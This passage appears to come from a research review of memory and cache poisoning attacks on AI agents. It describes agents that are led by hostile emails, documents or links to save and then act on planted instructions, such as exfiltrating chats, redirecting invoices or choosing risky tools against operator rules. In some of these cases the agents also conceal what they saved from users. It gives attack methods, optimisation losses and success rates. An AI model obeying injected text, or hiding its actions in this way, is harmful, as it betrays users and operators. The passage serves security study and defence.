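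However, LMCache, an open-source cache layer that works with vLLM, offers the vulnerable kind of reuse as an option that operators must switch on, as LMCache's *CacheBlend* explains. An older page, LMCache's *Blending*, gives an example that sends three passages in one prompt, stores a cache for each, and reuses them in a different order with 15% of the tokens recomputed. The second and third passages therefore get conditioned caches. LMCache has since deprecated the mode that the example uses. NVIDIA's *LMCache* page describes how to connect LMCache to NVIDIA's own serving system, but having LMCache installed doesn't mean that the option is on.

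Operators have a reason to turn on position-independent reuse for agents. Agents often load the same documents after text that changes, so prefix caching can't reuse the documents' cached vectors. Chen (2026), in *Accelerating OpenClaw Agents with CacheBlend*, demonstrates this with a document that follows the user's question. On the second question, the model began its answer after 2.3 seconds with position-independent reuse and 4.1 seconds with prefix caching. The model had read the cached document after the first question, so the document's vectors could contain traces of that question.

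Separate caches for each user would stop one user from poisoning another's cache, but they wouldn't help in the office example, where the supplier's document and the invoicing rules are in the same user's prompt. Neither attack has been tried in a case like this, but the cached vectors would depend on the earlier text in the same way.

### Recomputing the cache from the retained text

The direct remedy, used in *KV-Repurpose*, is to compute each passage's cache from that passage alone. When a document isn't in the cache, the software first sends the model a request that contains only the document and a fixed system prompt, and stores the result. It then uses the stored cache to process the user's request. Text that a user or supplier wrote elsewhere therefore can't affect the document's vectors.

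The extra computation is small because the model doesn't have to process the document again for the user's request. The design also keeps the efficiency gain from reusing caches. In a simulated workload with 30 GB of storage, it found 63.9% of tokens in its cache, compared with 3.3% for prefix caching.

The main drawback of isolated caches is lower answer quality, which depends on the task. For questions about a single document, they scored the same as full recomputation (0.42 on a measure of word overlap with the correct answer). When the model had to combine several documents, each encoded without seeing the others, the score fell from 0.71 to 0.60 on one benchmark, from 0.80 to 0.50 on another and from 0.61 to 0.40 on a third. An operator could start from isolated caches and recompute some tokens in the new prompt, which might recover part of the loss without bringing back the old residual.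 *KV-Repurpose* does not test this combination.

An operator who can't accept the loss can recompute the whole passage in every new prompt. This removes the residual completely and keeps full quality, but it gives up the time saved by reusing the cache. In Chen's demonstration, answers would start about 1.7 seconds later.

When a system saves its own answers, recomputing the cache from the saved text alone would remove the influence of the misleading reasoning but leave the attacker's wrong answer in the store. Zhu and colleagues suggest inspecting everything that contributed to a cache before saving it, including the prompt and the discarded reasoning. That would address both parts of their attack but require checking much more text.

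## How attacker text gets written into agent memory

An attacker's text has to look worth saving to get into agent memory, whereas a reused cache keeps traces of a deleted document by accident.

In the office example, the record of Monday's session contains the text of the supplier's document, along with the user's messages and the assistant's replies. When the session ends, the memory software prompts a language model to extract anything worth keeping from this record. The model writes a note that the user wants copies of outgoing invoices sent to a certain address. The store already has a note about how the user likes invoices laid out, so the software merges the two. The merged note doesn't mention the supplier, so on Friday it looks like any other preference.

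Yang and colleagues write the saving step as

$$M_t = U(M_{t-1}, \tau_t)$$

Here $M_t$ is the memory after session $t$, $\tau_t$ is the record of that session, and $U$ is whatever extracting, linking and merging the memory software does. An attacker who controls one tool result controls part of $\tau_t$. The memory can show a statement's source only if $U$ preserves that information, and Dash and colleagues report that current systems have no robust way to do this.

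### Four write channels and nine weaknesses

The Monday example uses one route into memory. Dash and colleagues describe four, which differ in what triggers the write and what determines its content.

| Channel | What starts the write | What decides the content |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit instruction | Text that tells the agent to remember something | The instruction |
| Saving policy | New content that seems to fit a standing rule, such as one to save relevant information | The model's judgement of what fits |
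| Compaction | A full context window or the end of a session | The compaction prompt and the model's summary |
| Experience to procedure | A new workflow, a recovered error, a correction from the user or a finished task | The model's judgement that the steps are reusable |

Only the first channel requires text that looks like a command. For the others, the supplier's document could state that copies of invoices go to the outside address, as if this were company practice.

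Dash and colleagues attribute the danger to nine weaknesses. Two are in the model: the missing boundary that makes prompt injection possible, and the inability to reliably tell where a statement in the context came from. Two more are in the prompts, where rules about what to save are often vague and compaction prompts usually don't ask the model to separate trusted from untrusted sources.

The other five weaknesses are in the software. All sources share one context. Nothing checks a memory entry between the decision to save it and the saving, and nothing checks a new procedure either. An outsider can also influence when compaction happens by sending enough text to fill the context while the hostile part is still in it. Finally, an agent that revises its own procedures treats every run without an error as confirmation, so it may build later steps around a planted one.

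This list comes from an analysis of how agents work. The accompanying experiments compare kinds of attack, so they don't show how much each weakness contributes.

### Demonstrations on ChatGPT and Gemini

The security researcher Johann Rehberger showed in 2024 that outside text could write to ChatGPT's memory. ChatGPT saved memories with a tool called "bio" and put them into the context of later chats. *ChatGPT*, a post on Rehberger's blog Embrace The Red, describes three routes, including a Google document that the user referred to in a chat and an uploaded image. ChatGPT saved every item listed in the document as a memory and recalled the items in a new conversation.

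Attacks through web pages were harder. ChatGPT read the hostile page but didn't call the memory tool until Rehberger combined the request to save a memory with a request to create an image, which worked at least two or three times. Delaying the memory write until a later message also worked occasionally. He concluded that the protection came from the model's behaviour and that the software had no firm rule against saving memories after reading outside text.

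Injected text could also use the same tool to delete all of a user's memories. The user could notice, because ChatGPT displayed a "Memory updated" message with a link to the change. OpenAI closed Rehberger's report as a model safety issue, not a security vulnerability.

A second post, Embrace The Red's *Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory (SpAIware)*, describes an attack on the ChatGPT app for macOS. A website planted a memory that told the model to load an invisible image from the attacker's server and include the conversation in the image's address. Because the instruction was stored in memory, it also leaked later chats. OpenAI fixed the leak in September 2024, but according to Rehberger, websites and documents could still add memories.

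Google's Gemini had a stronger protection when Rehberger tested it in late 2024, as it generally avoided sensitive tools while handling untrusted text. *Hacking Gemini's Memory with Prompt Injection and Delayed Tool Invocation* (Embrace The Red, February 2025) explains how he got around this. The user asks Gemini to summarize a document. Hidden text in the document makes Gemini end the summary with an instruction to save certain false facts if the user gives an ordinary reply such as "yes", and then a question that invites such a reply. When the user answers, Gemini saves the false facts as if the user had asked it to. Rehberger then asked for his age, and Gemini gave the false one from its memory.

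Google rated the risk as low in both likelihood and impact. The attack's requirements partly support that rating, since the user has to open the document and keep chatting. Gemini also shows a notice when it saves something to memory.

Dash and colleagues count the Gemini case among real-world incidents, but it was a researcher's demonstration with his own subscription. These posts prove that outside text could reach the memory of two widely used products. They give no success rates, and they don't show that anyone used the technique against real users.

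### Links that ask an assistant to remember a company

In February 2026, evidence emerged that companies were trying to poison AI assistants' memory to promote themselves. Microsoft (2026) examined AI-related links in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 different prompts, from 31 companies, meant to influence an assistant's memory. All were real businesses, and they worked in more than a dozen industries, including health and finance.

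The links typically sat behind a "Summarize with AI" button. Clicking it opens the user's assistant with a pre-filled prompt to summarize the page and either remember the company as a trusted source or recommend it in future. Microsoft traced the practice to free tools for adding these buttons to websites. The tools' makers advertise them as a way to get cited more often by AI.

An attack through these links is easier in one respect than one through a hostile document, because the prompt arrives as the user's own message and the model doesn't have to mistake data for an instruction. Dash and colleagues exclude attackers who can submit text as the user, so their results don't cover this case.

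However, Microsoft observed attempts, and it does not report how many assistants saved one of the companies' prompts or whether any user later received a different recommendation. It used an invented website to show how an assistant could come to list a site as a trusted source, and its story of a finance chief who signs a large contract on a poisoned assistant's advice is hypothetical. Microsoft says that the prompts' effectiveness varied between assistants and over time. Several behaviours that people had previously reported in its own assistant, Copilot, no longer occurred.

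### From database access to ordinary questions

In May 2024, Rehberger reported to OpenAI that attackers could write to memory through outside content. The academic work that measured success rates first assumed attackers with much more access, and only later demonstrated attacks that needed as little as his.

In the attack that Chen, Xiang and colleagues (2024), in *AgentPoison*, published that July, the attacker can add records to the agent's store. The agent keeps past questions with their solutions, turns each question into a vector called an embedding, and retrieves the records closest to a new question. The attacker adds a few records whose questions contain a trigger phrase and whose solutions contain the harmful action. To make the agent retrieve them, the attacker searches for a trigger $x$ that minimises

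$$-\frac{1}{N|Q|}\sum_{n}\sum_{q}\lVert E(q\oplus x)-c_n\rVert+\frac{\lambda}{|Q|}\sum_{q}\lVert E(q\oplus x)-\bar{E}(x)\rVert$$

where $E(q \oplus x)$ is the embedding of question $q$ with the trigger added, $c_1, \ldots, c_N$ are the centres of the clusters that ordinary questions form, and $\bar{E}(x)$ is the average embedding of the questions with the trigger. The first term pushes these questions away from ordinary ones, and the second pulls them together. A later question with the trigger therefore lands near the poisoned records, while normal questions don't.

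In tests on driving, question-answering and healthcare agents, the poison made up less than 0.1% of the memory store. The paper's summary gives an average attack success rate above 80%, but the breakdown shows 82% for retrieval alone, and the whole attack worked in 63% of trials. Besides access to the store, the attacker needs the trigger to appear in the victim's request, which is a strong requirement.

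*Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes MINJA, an attack that needs only an ordinary account on an agent whose users share one memory. In one example, the attacker wants a medical agent to answer any question about patient A with patient B's data. The agent saves each question with its own reasoning and uses similar past cases as examples. The attacker therefore has to get the agent to produce the bad reasoning itself.

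The attacker asks a normal question about patient A and adds a remark that A's data is now stored under B. The agent follows the remark, uses B's data in place of A's, and saves the case to memory. The attacker then asks more questions with shorter and shorter versions of the remark. Each time, the agent retrieves its earlier cases and follows their pattern, until it substitutes B for A with no remark at all. The final records contain a harmless question and false reasoning in the agent's own words. When a genuine question about patient A arrives, the agent retrieves these records because the wording is similar.

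MINJA got malicious records into memory in 98.2% of attempts on average, and the agents later reproduced the malicious reasoning in 76.8%. The first rate is high partly because, in the agents that Dong and colleagues describe, user feedback determines whether a case enters memory, and the attacker is the user giving that feedback when the records are written.

The more important limit is that the attack depends on shared memory. If an assistant kept separate memories for each person, attackers could poison only their own. *MemPoison* (Wang, Chen and Yang, 2026) gives Anthropic's Claude Tag as an example of a shared assistant. It serves everyone in a Slack channel and accumulates context from all of them.

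### MemGhost's single email

An attacker who uses outside content doesn't need an account. *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tests MemGhost, an attack in which the attacker sends the victim one email and gets no feedback. The attack succeeds only if the email makes the agent save a false memory, the agent's reply doesn't reveal this to the user, and the memory changes what the agent does in a later session.

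The attacker trains a small language model to write such emails. For each draft, an imitation agent on the attacker's own computer reads the email, and a judge model scores the result by

$$R = R_{\text{inj}}\,(R_{\text{stl}} + \lambda)$$

$R_{\text{inj}}$ measures how well the agent saved the intended memory and is zero if it saved nothing. $R_{\text{stl}}$ measures how little the agent's reply reveals. The small constant $\lambda$ gives some credit to early drafts that get the memory saved but are noticed. The score also depends on where the agent saves the memory, with full credit for a file it loads in every session and only a fifth for a note it has to search for. The attacker therefore learns to target places where later retrieval is certain.

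The researchers built 108 test cases, called WhisperBench, and used 56 to test the trained attacker. Each puts the hostile email among harmless ones on a real mail server. The headline success rates of 87.5% for OpenClaw with GPT-5.4 and 71.4% for an agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6 come from background runs, in which the agent checks mail on a schedule and may not message the user at all. The attack did less well when the user had asked the agent to check the inbox:

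| Agent and mode | Memory written | Unnoticed | Later behaviour changed | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, background | 96.4% | 100% | 87.5% | 87.5% |
| GPT-5.4, at the user's request | 94.6% | 82.1% | 87.5% | 75.0% |
| Sonnet 4.6, background | 73.2% | 73.2% | 71.4% | 71.4% |
| Sonnet 4.6, at the user's request | 51.8% | 51.8% | 48.2% | 48.2% |

With 56 cases, the combined rates have standard errors of about 4 to 7 percentage points. Sonnet's figures in the first two columns match. Since a failed attempt still counts as unnoticed if the reply doesn't mention it, the match suggests that the agent mentioned the attack in its reply whenever it didn't save the memory.

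Five cruder, handwritten emails that openly told the agent to save the text and say nothing never succeeded end to end against either model. The demand for secrecy may itself have caused these failures, so other untrained attacks might still succeed. MemGhost also did less well against more verbose agents. When a user asked it to check mail, MiniMax-M2.5 saved the memory in 98.2% of cases but kept this from appearing in its replies in only 21.4%, because it tended to print its reasoning. Users can also often expose the attack by explicitly asking what the agent did.

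Two choices in the setup make the later effects look more certain than they would be in ordinary use. The researchers started with 200 candidate cases, inserted each false memory by hand into OpenClaw with GPT-5.4, and kept only the cases that changed its behaviour. They also assumed that the email had already passed any spam filter. All the tests ran in isolated containers with invented users, and the study reports no use of MemGhost outside the laboratory.

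The amount of access has fallen a long way in two years, even though the success rates measure different things:

| Attack | What the attacker needs | Written to memory | Later stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentPoison | Ability to add records to the store, and a trigger in the victim's request | Assumed | 82% retrieved, 63% whole attack |
| MINJA | An account on an agent with shared memory | 98.2% | 76.8% reproduced the malicious reasoning |
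| MemGhost, GPT-5.4 | An email that reaches the agent | 94.6–96.4% | 75.0–87.5% written, unnoticed and used |

### Six kinds of attack on OpenClaw and Hermes

Dash and colleagues tested outside content more broadly with a benchmark called MPBench. Its 3,240 cases hide hostile text in emails, files, web pages and other material that an agent reads for a task. After the session, a judge model checks whether the agent's memory contains the attacker's instruction or a paraphrase of it. The agent then receives a related question in a new session, and the judge checks whether the response follows the saved instruction. Both agents used the GPT-OSS-120B model with default settings.

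The "used" columns count only the cases in which the agent had saved the instruction, and they cover retrieval and use together.

| Attack | What the hostile text does | OpenClaw: written | OpenClaw: used | Hermes: written | Hermes: used |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit command | Tells the agent to remember something | 18.3% | 44.2% | 42.7% | 86.3% |
| Conditional command | Delays the write until the user gives a common reply | 67.9% | 13.8% | 76.0% | 92.8% |
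| Repetition before compaction | Repeats a claim so that the summary treats it as important | 45.1% | 11.3% | 85.2% | 69.9% |
| Plausible fact | States a false policy or preference with no command | 8.3% | 5.9% | 64.5% | 42.1% |
| False precedent | Imitates a record of an earlier successful task | 31.7% | 11.7% | 73.3% | 35.5% |
| Poisoned procedure | Adds a step to a task that the agent turns into a reusable skill | Not applicable | Not applicable | 58.3% | 61.7% |
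| Average | | 34.3% | 17.4% | 66.7% | 64.7% |

Multiplying the two rates for each attack gives the share of cases that worked from start to finish. This share averages about 5% for OpenClaw and 43% for Hermes, a much larger difference than at either stage alone.

Rehberger's trick of waiting for the user's reply also worked better for writing to OpenClaw's memory, succeeding 68% of the time against 18% for a direct command, but few of those entries affected OpenClaw later. With the supplier's line, for example, the assistant might save the outside address on Monday and still send Friday's invoice only to the customer.

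Dash and colleagues conclude that agents which write and retrieve memory more aggressively are easier to exploit. Hermes has a looser policy for saving memories than OpenClaw, and it compacts its memory at 2,200 characters, a threshold hostile text can easily reach. It also puts saved memory into the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions) at the start of each session. They describe OpenClaw as retrieving memory only when the agent calls a search tool.

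The explanation is sensible, but it rests on one model and two agents that differ in many ways. MemGhost produced a different ranking. With GPT-5.4, it succeeded 87.5% of the time on OpenClaw and 82.1% on Hermes in background runs, and 75.0% and 51.8% respectively when the user had asked for the mail check.

The two studies may not conflict. Zhang and colleagues note that OpenClaw loads certain core files in every session, and they trained MemGhost to get its memories into such files. An attacker who does this avoids the search step that protected OpenClaw in MPBench. A cautious agent may therefore resist ordinary hostile text but not text optimised against a similar agent.

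MPBench also simplifies how the hostile text arrives. For email, Slack and web pages, it places the text beside the user's request, with an instruction to the agent to treat the text as untrusted. Real mail rarely comes with such a warning, so the rates for these cases could be higher in practice.

### Surviving extraction and rewriting

Many memory systems save a condensed version of what they read, which can break an attack. The software may drop a trigger phrase that looks like noise, or store the trigger and the harmful claim as separate entries. It may also paraphrase the trigger, so that a later request with the original wording no longer retrieves it.

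MemPoison addresses each of these problems. Wang and colleagues first put the trigger and the harmful claim into one sentence in which each depends on the other, so that an extractor tends to keep them together. They then choose a trigger that resembles a proper name, because models usually copy names exactly when they rewrite text. To measure the resemblance, they use a separate model trained to recognise names and minimise

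$$-\frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B}\frac{1}{|\tau|}\sum_{t \in \tau}\log p(\text{name}\mid t, s_i)$$

Here $\tau$ is the trigger, $s_1, \ldots, s_B$ are sentences that contain it, and $p$ is the probability that the recogniser labels token $t$ of the trigger as part of a name. The result is small when every part of the trigger looks like a name in every sentence. Two further terms move the embeddings of texts with the trigger closer together and away from those of ordinary texts, much as in AgentPoison.

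Suppose the supplier's document says that an invented standard with a product-like name requires copies of invoices to go to the outside address. The standard is the reason for the rule, so a summary may keep both the name and the rule. The memory entry would then stay inactive until a later document or request mentioned the standard.

Across several agents and memory systems, Wang and colleagues report success rates of up to 95% at getting the agent to give the harmful response. The attacker also has to make the trigger appear again, perhaps by putting it in a second document or by choosing a phrase the victim is likely to use. MemGhost doesn't require this, because its memories take effect when the user asks an ordinary question on the subject.

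The attacker doesn't need to know which embedding model the victim uses. Wang and colleagues optimised the trigger on a freely available model and found that it worked with others. The attacker could deliver it through a shared conversation, for example by posting it in a Slack channel they belong to. Delivering it through outside content, such as a web page, is harder because the attacker has to get someone else's agent to store it.

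### False lessons from genuine records

All of these attacks put something false into memory, even if only in the agent's reasoning. *MemForm* (Pan, Shao and colleagues, 2026) shows that an agent can also learn a bad rule from records that are each true.

In one of their scenarios, an agent should merge duplicate support tickets only if the account and order numbers match. Suppose it once merged two tickets without checking, and the customer was satisfied because the tickets did belong together. The record of that case is accurate, but if the agent concludes from it that checking is unnecessary, it will eventually merge tickets from two different customers.

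MemForm attacks memory formation in five ways. The first writes a wrong rule directly into memory, and the second adds forged records. The other three use only genuine records: one changes the circumstances the records cover, another changes which records the agent keeps, and the last changes the order in which it processes them. An attack counts as successful if the agent chooses the wrong action with the poisoned memory but the right action both with a clean memory and with no memory.

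The table gives the lowest and highest rates among six models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash.

| What the experimenters change | All records genuine? | Wrong action, multiple choice | Wrong action, free answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The saved rule itself | No | 20–91% | 48–96% |
| The evidence | No, some are forged | 19–79% | 25–83% |
| The circumstances covered | Yes | 47–71% | 52–75% |
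| Which records the agent keeps | Yes | 52–84% | 66–91% |
| The order of the records | Yes | 37–95% | 43–91% |

Selecting genuine records worked better than forging them in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and answer format. The difference was largest for Claude Sonnet 5, which chose the wrong action in 19% of multiple-choice cases with forged records and 52% with selected ones. The forged records describe plainly careless decisions that turned out well, such as merging tickets with different order numbers, and a capable model may be less likely to follow them. The two rates come from different sets of questions, so the comparison is approximate.

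Missing information explains most of the selection effect. On the same questions, DeepSeek-V4-Flash kept to the right action 29% of the time when it learned from the selected records and 96% when it could use the full pool they came from. Claude Sonnet 5's rate rose from 48% to 94%. A memory system that discards records to save space could therefore produce the same mistake without an attacker.

In the ordering test, the agent processes six records in sequence, three in favour of each action, and updates its memory as it goes. The poisoned order ends with the records that favour the wrong action. DeepSeek chose the right action in 42% of cases after this order and in 78% after random orders. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that the effect may come partly from the agent giving more weight to recent records, and that it depends on how the software updates the agent's memory.

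MemForm tests what could go wrong if someone influenced how an agent forms memories. The experimenters supplied that influence themselves, so MemForm doesn't test whether an outside attacker could. Some of it seems possible from outside. For example, a supplier could send several genuine changes of delivery address, each of which the assistant accepts without a phone call, and no problem follows. The assistant might save the lesson that this supplier's changes need no checking, and apply it when a new bank account number arrives. The supplier could also control the order of the messages to some extent by timing them. Deciding which records the software keeps would be much harder.

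## How a stored entry is recalled and changes later behaviour

A saved note about invoices does nothing on Friday unless the memory software loads it and the assistant acts on it. The chance that an attack works from start to finish is therefore a product of three rates:

$$P(\text{success}) = P(W)\times P(R\mid W)\times P(U\mid W,R)$$

$W$ means that the system writes the entry, $R$ that it retrieves the entry in a later session, and $U$ that the entry changes what the agent does. Suppose the system writes the entry 95% of the time, retrieves a written entry 80% of the time, and acts on a retrieved entry 70% of the time. The attack then works about 53% of the time (0.95 × 0.80 × 0.70 = 0.532). A study that tested only the last stage could correctly report a 70% success rate for the same attack.

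The product of the rates is exact only if each rate is measured on cases that passed the previous stage. Researchers often measure the stages on separate sets of cases, which makes the product an estimate.

### Sleeper memories

In *Hidden in Memory* (May 2026), Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues measured all three stages of what they call sleeper memory poisoning. The attacker controls only something the user gives the assistant to read, such as a document or code repository. Hidden text in it makes the assistant save a false memory about the user, for example that exported files should always go to a certain address. The memory has no effect until a later request makes it relevant.

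The hidden text is a reusable template that works with many documents and many false memories. One language model proposed templates, another explained why they had failed, and the first revised them. The attacker can also reword the memory $m$ so that a similarity search is more likely to find it:

$$\tilde m^{*}=\arg\max_{\tilde m}\ \frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q\in Q}\cos\big(e(\tilde m),e(q)\big)$$

$Q$ is a set of questions the user might ask later, and $e$ maps a text to its embedding. A judge model rejects any rewording $\tilde m$ that changes the meaning.

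The writing test used 700 pairs, each made up of a document and a false memory. In 500 pairs the memory was meant to influence conversation, for instance through an invented preference, and in the other 200 it was meant to change an agent's actions. The table gives writing rates for assistants that save memories themselves. The last three columns show how often an agent acted on a memory already in its context.

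| Model | Written: conversation | Written: agent action | Used: related task | Used: unrelated task | Used: all agent tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8% | 91.5% | 79% | 13% | 46.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4% | 97.0% | 83% | 14% | 48.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 96.2% | 88.5% | 80% | 11% | 45.5% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 95.0% | 81.0% | 82% | 12% | 47.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.6% | 67.0% | 89% | 17% | 53.0% |
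| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.2% | 6.5% | 60% | 6% | 33.0% |

False memories were saved less often when a separate memory manager decided what to save. The manager saw the user's question and the assistant's reply but not the document, so the false memory had to get into the reply first. GPT-5.5's writing rate for agent actions fell from 91.5% to 46.5%. Claude often told the user that it had found and rejected a hidden instruction. When the other models didn't follow a hidden instruction, they usually didn't warn the user.

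For the later stages, the researchers inserted the false memories by hand among harmless ones so they could test models that had rarely written such memories themselves. A separate model that picked out relevant memories retrieved the false one for 94–98% of related agent tasks and 13–18% of unrelated ones. A plain similarity search, which always returned the five closest of 40 to 60 memories, was much less selective. It retrieved the agent-action memories at least 98% of the time, even when the task was unrelated.

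Memories about sending data elsewhere were among the hardest to get models to save, but once they were in context, every model acted on them more often than on any other category of memory. The supplier's line about invoices is one such memory. A model that rarely saves such instructions may therefore still follow one that it has already saved.

### What the figure of 60 to 89% counts

The study's main result is that poisoned memories caused the attacker's intended actions in 60–89% of evaluations, but its descriptions of this range differ. The preprint's abstract applies it to cases where the memory was successfully retrieved, while the conference abstract of *Hidden in Memory* applies it to cases where the memory was successfully injected (written). The preprint's introduction gives the same range as a retrieval rate.

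The detailed results support the first description, but both abstracts omit that the figures cover only the 100 tasks per model related to the planted memory, and that this memory was in the agent's context every time. Over all 200 agent tasks, the range is 33–53%. The judge also counted failed attempts to carry out the harmful action.

Pulipaka and colleagues report end-to-end rates of 3–66% for related agent tasks, depending on the model, and at most 5% for unrelated ones. For memories meant to influence conversation, the rates on related questions are 41–74%. Multiplying GPT-5.4's rates for each stage on related agent tasks gives 79% (0.97 × 0.98 × 0.83), which is higher than any model's end-to-end rate, so the end-to-end calculation must use somewhat different inputs from the reported stage rates.

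They also tried some attacks by hand on the public web versions of three assistants. ChatGPT and Claude each saved the false memory in 24 of 25 cases, and Kimi did in 22 of 25. These attacks had already worked in the simulation, which explains why Claude did so much worse in the live tests. The live tests covered only writing to memory.

### Staying retrievable as the memory fills

To be recalled, a planted entry has to compete with everything the system saves afterwards. *InjecMEM* (Tian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents an attack designed for this problem. The attacker sends the agent one message, and the memory software logs the exchange word for word. The message contains an anchor that helps the software find the entry and a command that makes the model give a preset answer.

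Their main target, MemoryOS, groups past exchanges into topics. It scores how well an exchange $p$ fits a topic $g$ by

$$\mathrm{sim}(p,g)=\lambda\cos\big(E(p),E(\sigma(g))\big)+(1-\lambda)\,f\big(p,\sigma(g)\big)$$

where $\sigma(g)$ is a summary of the topic, $E$ produces embeddings, $f$ measures keyword overlap and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two. The anchor raises both terms. For health, it tells the software which keywords to assign and then lists many illnesses, symptoms and treatments, so it has something in common with almost any later question about health.

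The table shows how often the software retrieved the entry for questions about finance, averaged over all the questions up to that point.

| Anchor | First question | First 10 | First 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary paragraph on the topic | 51.6% | 22.8% | 5.6% |
| InjecMEM's broad anchor | 52.4% | 45.4% | 30.2% |

The broad anchor made almost no difference at first, but over 50 questions it was retrieved more than five times as often. Its retrieval rate was still falling, and because the rates are running averages, the rate at the fiftieth question was probably below 30%.

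The command has to work wherever the entry ends up in a long prompt. The attacker optimises it over many invented prompts $i$ and insertion points $j$ at once:

$$\mathcal{L}(c)=\mathbb{E}_{(i,j)}\big[-\log P(y_\star\mid C_{i,j}(c))\big]$$

Here $y_\star$ is the preset answer and $C_{i,j}(c)$ is prompt $i$ with the command $c$ inserted at point $j$. MemoryOS retrieved the entry 46.5% of the time, and the model gave the preset answer in 76.6% of those cases, for a joint rate of 35.6%. On MemGPT, the joint rate was 18.1%. Three other ways of writing the command, including one optimised for a single fixed prompt, never produced the preset answer.

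The attack needs the model's weights, and the tests used small open models. A command optimised on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 failed completely on the 3- and 14-billion versions, but optimising it on two sizes together raised its success rate once retrieved to 64% on the largest. Tian and colleagues designed the attack for software that stores the original text, so rewriting the text before storing it might well break the command. An attacker who types the message directly also needs a memory shared with the victim, as in MINJA, though a compromised tool could deliver the message instead.

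### Stored rules that change which tools an agent uses

A planted memory can also change how an agent does a task. Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) call this a memory control-flow attack in *From Storage to Steering*. For the office assistant, the stored rule might be to send invoices through a particular tool, or to send each invoice before checking it.

Researchers built test agents with two common frameworks, LangChain and LlamaIndex, and chose 36 tools for each. Every tool had a safe version and a risky one whose description marked it as harmful. The operator's instructions were to prefer the safe version. The researchers planted a preference for the risky version in the agent's memory, cleared the conversation, and gave the agent a harmless task. Across GPT-5 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, the agent used the risky tool in 97–100% of trials. Planted rules that changed the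 order of steps made the agent break a required sequence in 53–69% of trials. Neither effect occurred with no planted memory or with a harmless one, which is strong evidence that the planted memories caused them.

The basic setup favoured the attacker, since the memory held little else and the prompt told the agent to give stored preferences priority. Neither advantage mattered much, as the rate was at least 94% without the priority instruction and at least 92% with 100 harmless memories added. Summarising each conversation before saving it was a better defence, because only 61–64% of the rules survived, though the agents followed every rule that did.

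Correcting the agent in conversation had no lasting effect. After the agent used the risky tool, the researchers told it to go back to the safe one, but it relapsed in every trial when later tasks brought the stored rule back into the prompt. The correction had left that rule in memory, and retrieval kept making it prominent again. The test ran as one continuous session, so the agent hadn't lost the correction between sessions. A memory system that replaced old preferences with newer ones might have done better.

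Xu and colleagues also tried storing the operator's rules separately from the user's preferences and telling the agent that the operator's rules come first. In three of the six combinations of model and framework, the agent then used the risky tool in fewer than 10% of trials, but in two it still did so in about 60%, and in one the rate stayed at 100%.

### An attack optimised for all three stages

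Changes that help an attack at one stage can hurt it at another. Zang, Wang and colleagues (September 2026) measured this in *Transferable End-to-End Optimization for Indirect Long-Term Memory Poisoning in LLM Agents*, using four earlier attacks, including the sleeper attack and GhostWriter. Adding cues for retrieval reduced the average writing rate from 59.4% to 47.3%. The writing stage also damaged the cues, and the retrieval rate fell from 93.1% for the original text to 77.9% for the version the memory software saved. Multiplying the best writing rate of one design by the best retrieval rate of another therefore can't predict how a combined attack would do.

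Their own attack, PipePoison, runs a draft through local copies of agent systems and scores its writing, retrieval and use as $w$, $r$ and $u$, each between 0 and 1. It then computes a loss for each stage:

$$\ell_w=1-w,\qquad \ell_r=w(1-r),\qquad \ell_u=wr(1-u)$$

The three losses add up to $1-wru$, which is the total chance of failure if the scores are treated as probabilities. In the example at the start of the section, the losses are 0.05, 0.19 and 0.228, so the largest loss occurs at the use stage. PipePoison would revise only the part of the text responsible for use, then test the new draft.

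The evaluation covered 12 combinations of agent framework and memory software, with 300 tasks based on public memory tests. Each memory held 1,000 harmless entries, some of which contained the correct answers. On average, 76.1% of the poisoned texts got their message into memory and 73.4% of all the poisoned texts produced the attacker's outcome, so nearly all the failures occurred at the stage of writing to memory. The best earlier attack reached 54.3%, and without poison the agents produced the attacker's outcome in 0.35% of cases.

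The attacker doesn't need to know exactly which system the victim uses. Text optimised on three configurations worked 58–74% of the time on others. Further optimisation raised the rate to 91% on a known configuration but lowered it to 46–58% on unfamiliar ones, because the text became too specialised.

The attack's end-to-end success rate also depended on ordinary settings. It fell from about 70% to 34–39% when the agent loaded one memory per question instead of five, and to around 50% when the poisoned text was one of ten tool results instead of one of three. Zang and colleagues also tested eight defences, and the attack still worked in 41–66% of cases. The most effective defence was software that detects and merges contradictory memories.

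### How the risk builds up over many sessions

A stored entry gets a new chance to act in every later session. If the chance is 10% per session and the sessions are independent, the chance that the entry acts at least once in 20 sessions is

$$1-(1-0.10)^{20}=0.878$$

or about 88%. Real sessions aren't independent, because they share the same memory. Suppose the software saves the entry in only 10% of cases, but the agent then follows it every time. The average chance per session is still 10%, but the chance of at least one harmful session in 20 is also only 10%. The victims in that 10% would suffer in all 20 sessions.

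The chance of retrieving a poisoned entry also changes over time. New memories can displace the entry, and a user who notices something odd may delete it, but copies of the poisoned content make the next retrieval more likely.

Yang and colleagues' MemoryDojo benchmark, from November 2026, measures these effects by running the sessions in order and letting the memory change between them. It has 155 sequences of tasks involving office work, travel, banking and Slack. Each sequence has one poisoned tool result, usually in the first session. The next table covers the sequences that stay within one kind of work, with GPT-5.6-Luna as the agent's model. The first figure in each cell is for a plain hostile text, and the second is for a text optimised against that memory system. "Written" includes cases where only a fragment of the text survived.

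| Memory system | Written | Retrieved in later sessions | Later sessions affected | Sequences affected at least once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 99% / 98% | 90% / 93% | 21% / 44% | 46% / 71% |
| Graphiti | 98% / 100% | 33% / 31% | 8% / 9% | 25% / 30% |
| Letta | 99% / 96% | 65% / 72% | 15% / 46% | 17% / 51% |
| Mem0 | 61% / 77% | 57% / 72% | 8% / 21% | 15% / 40% |
| Memora | 98% / 99% | 86% / 93% | 20% / 30% | 39% / 67% |

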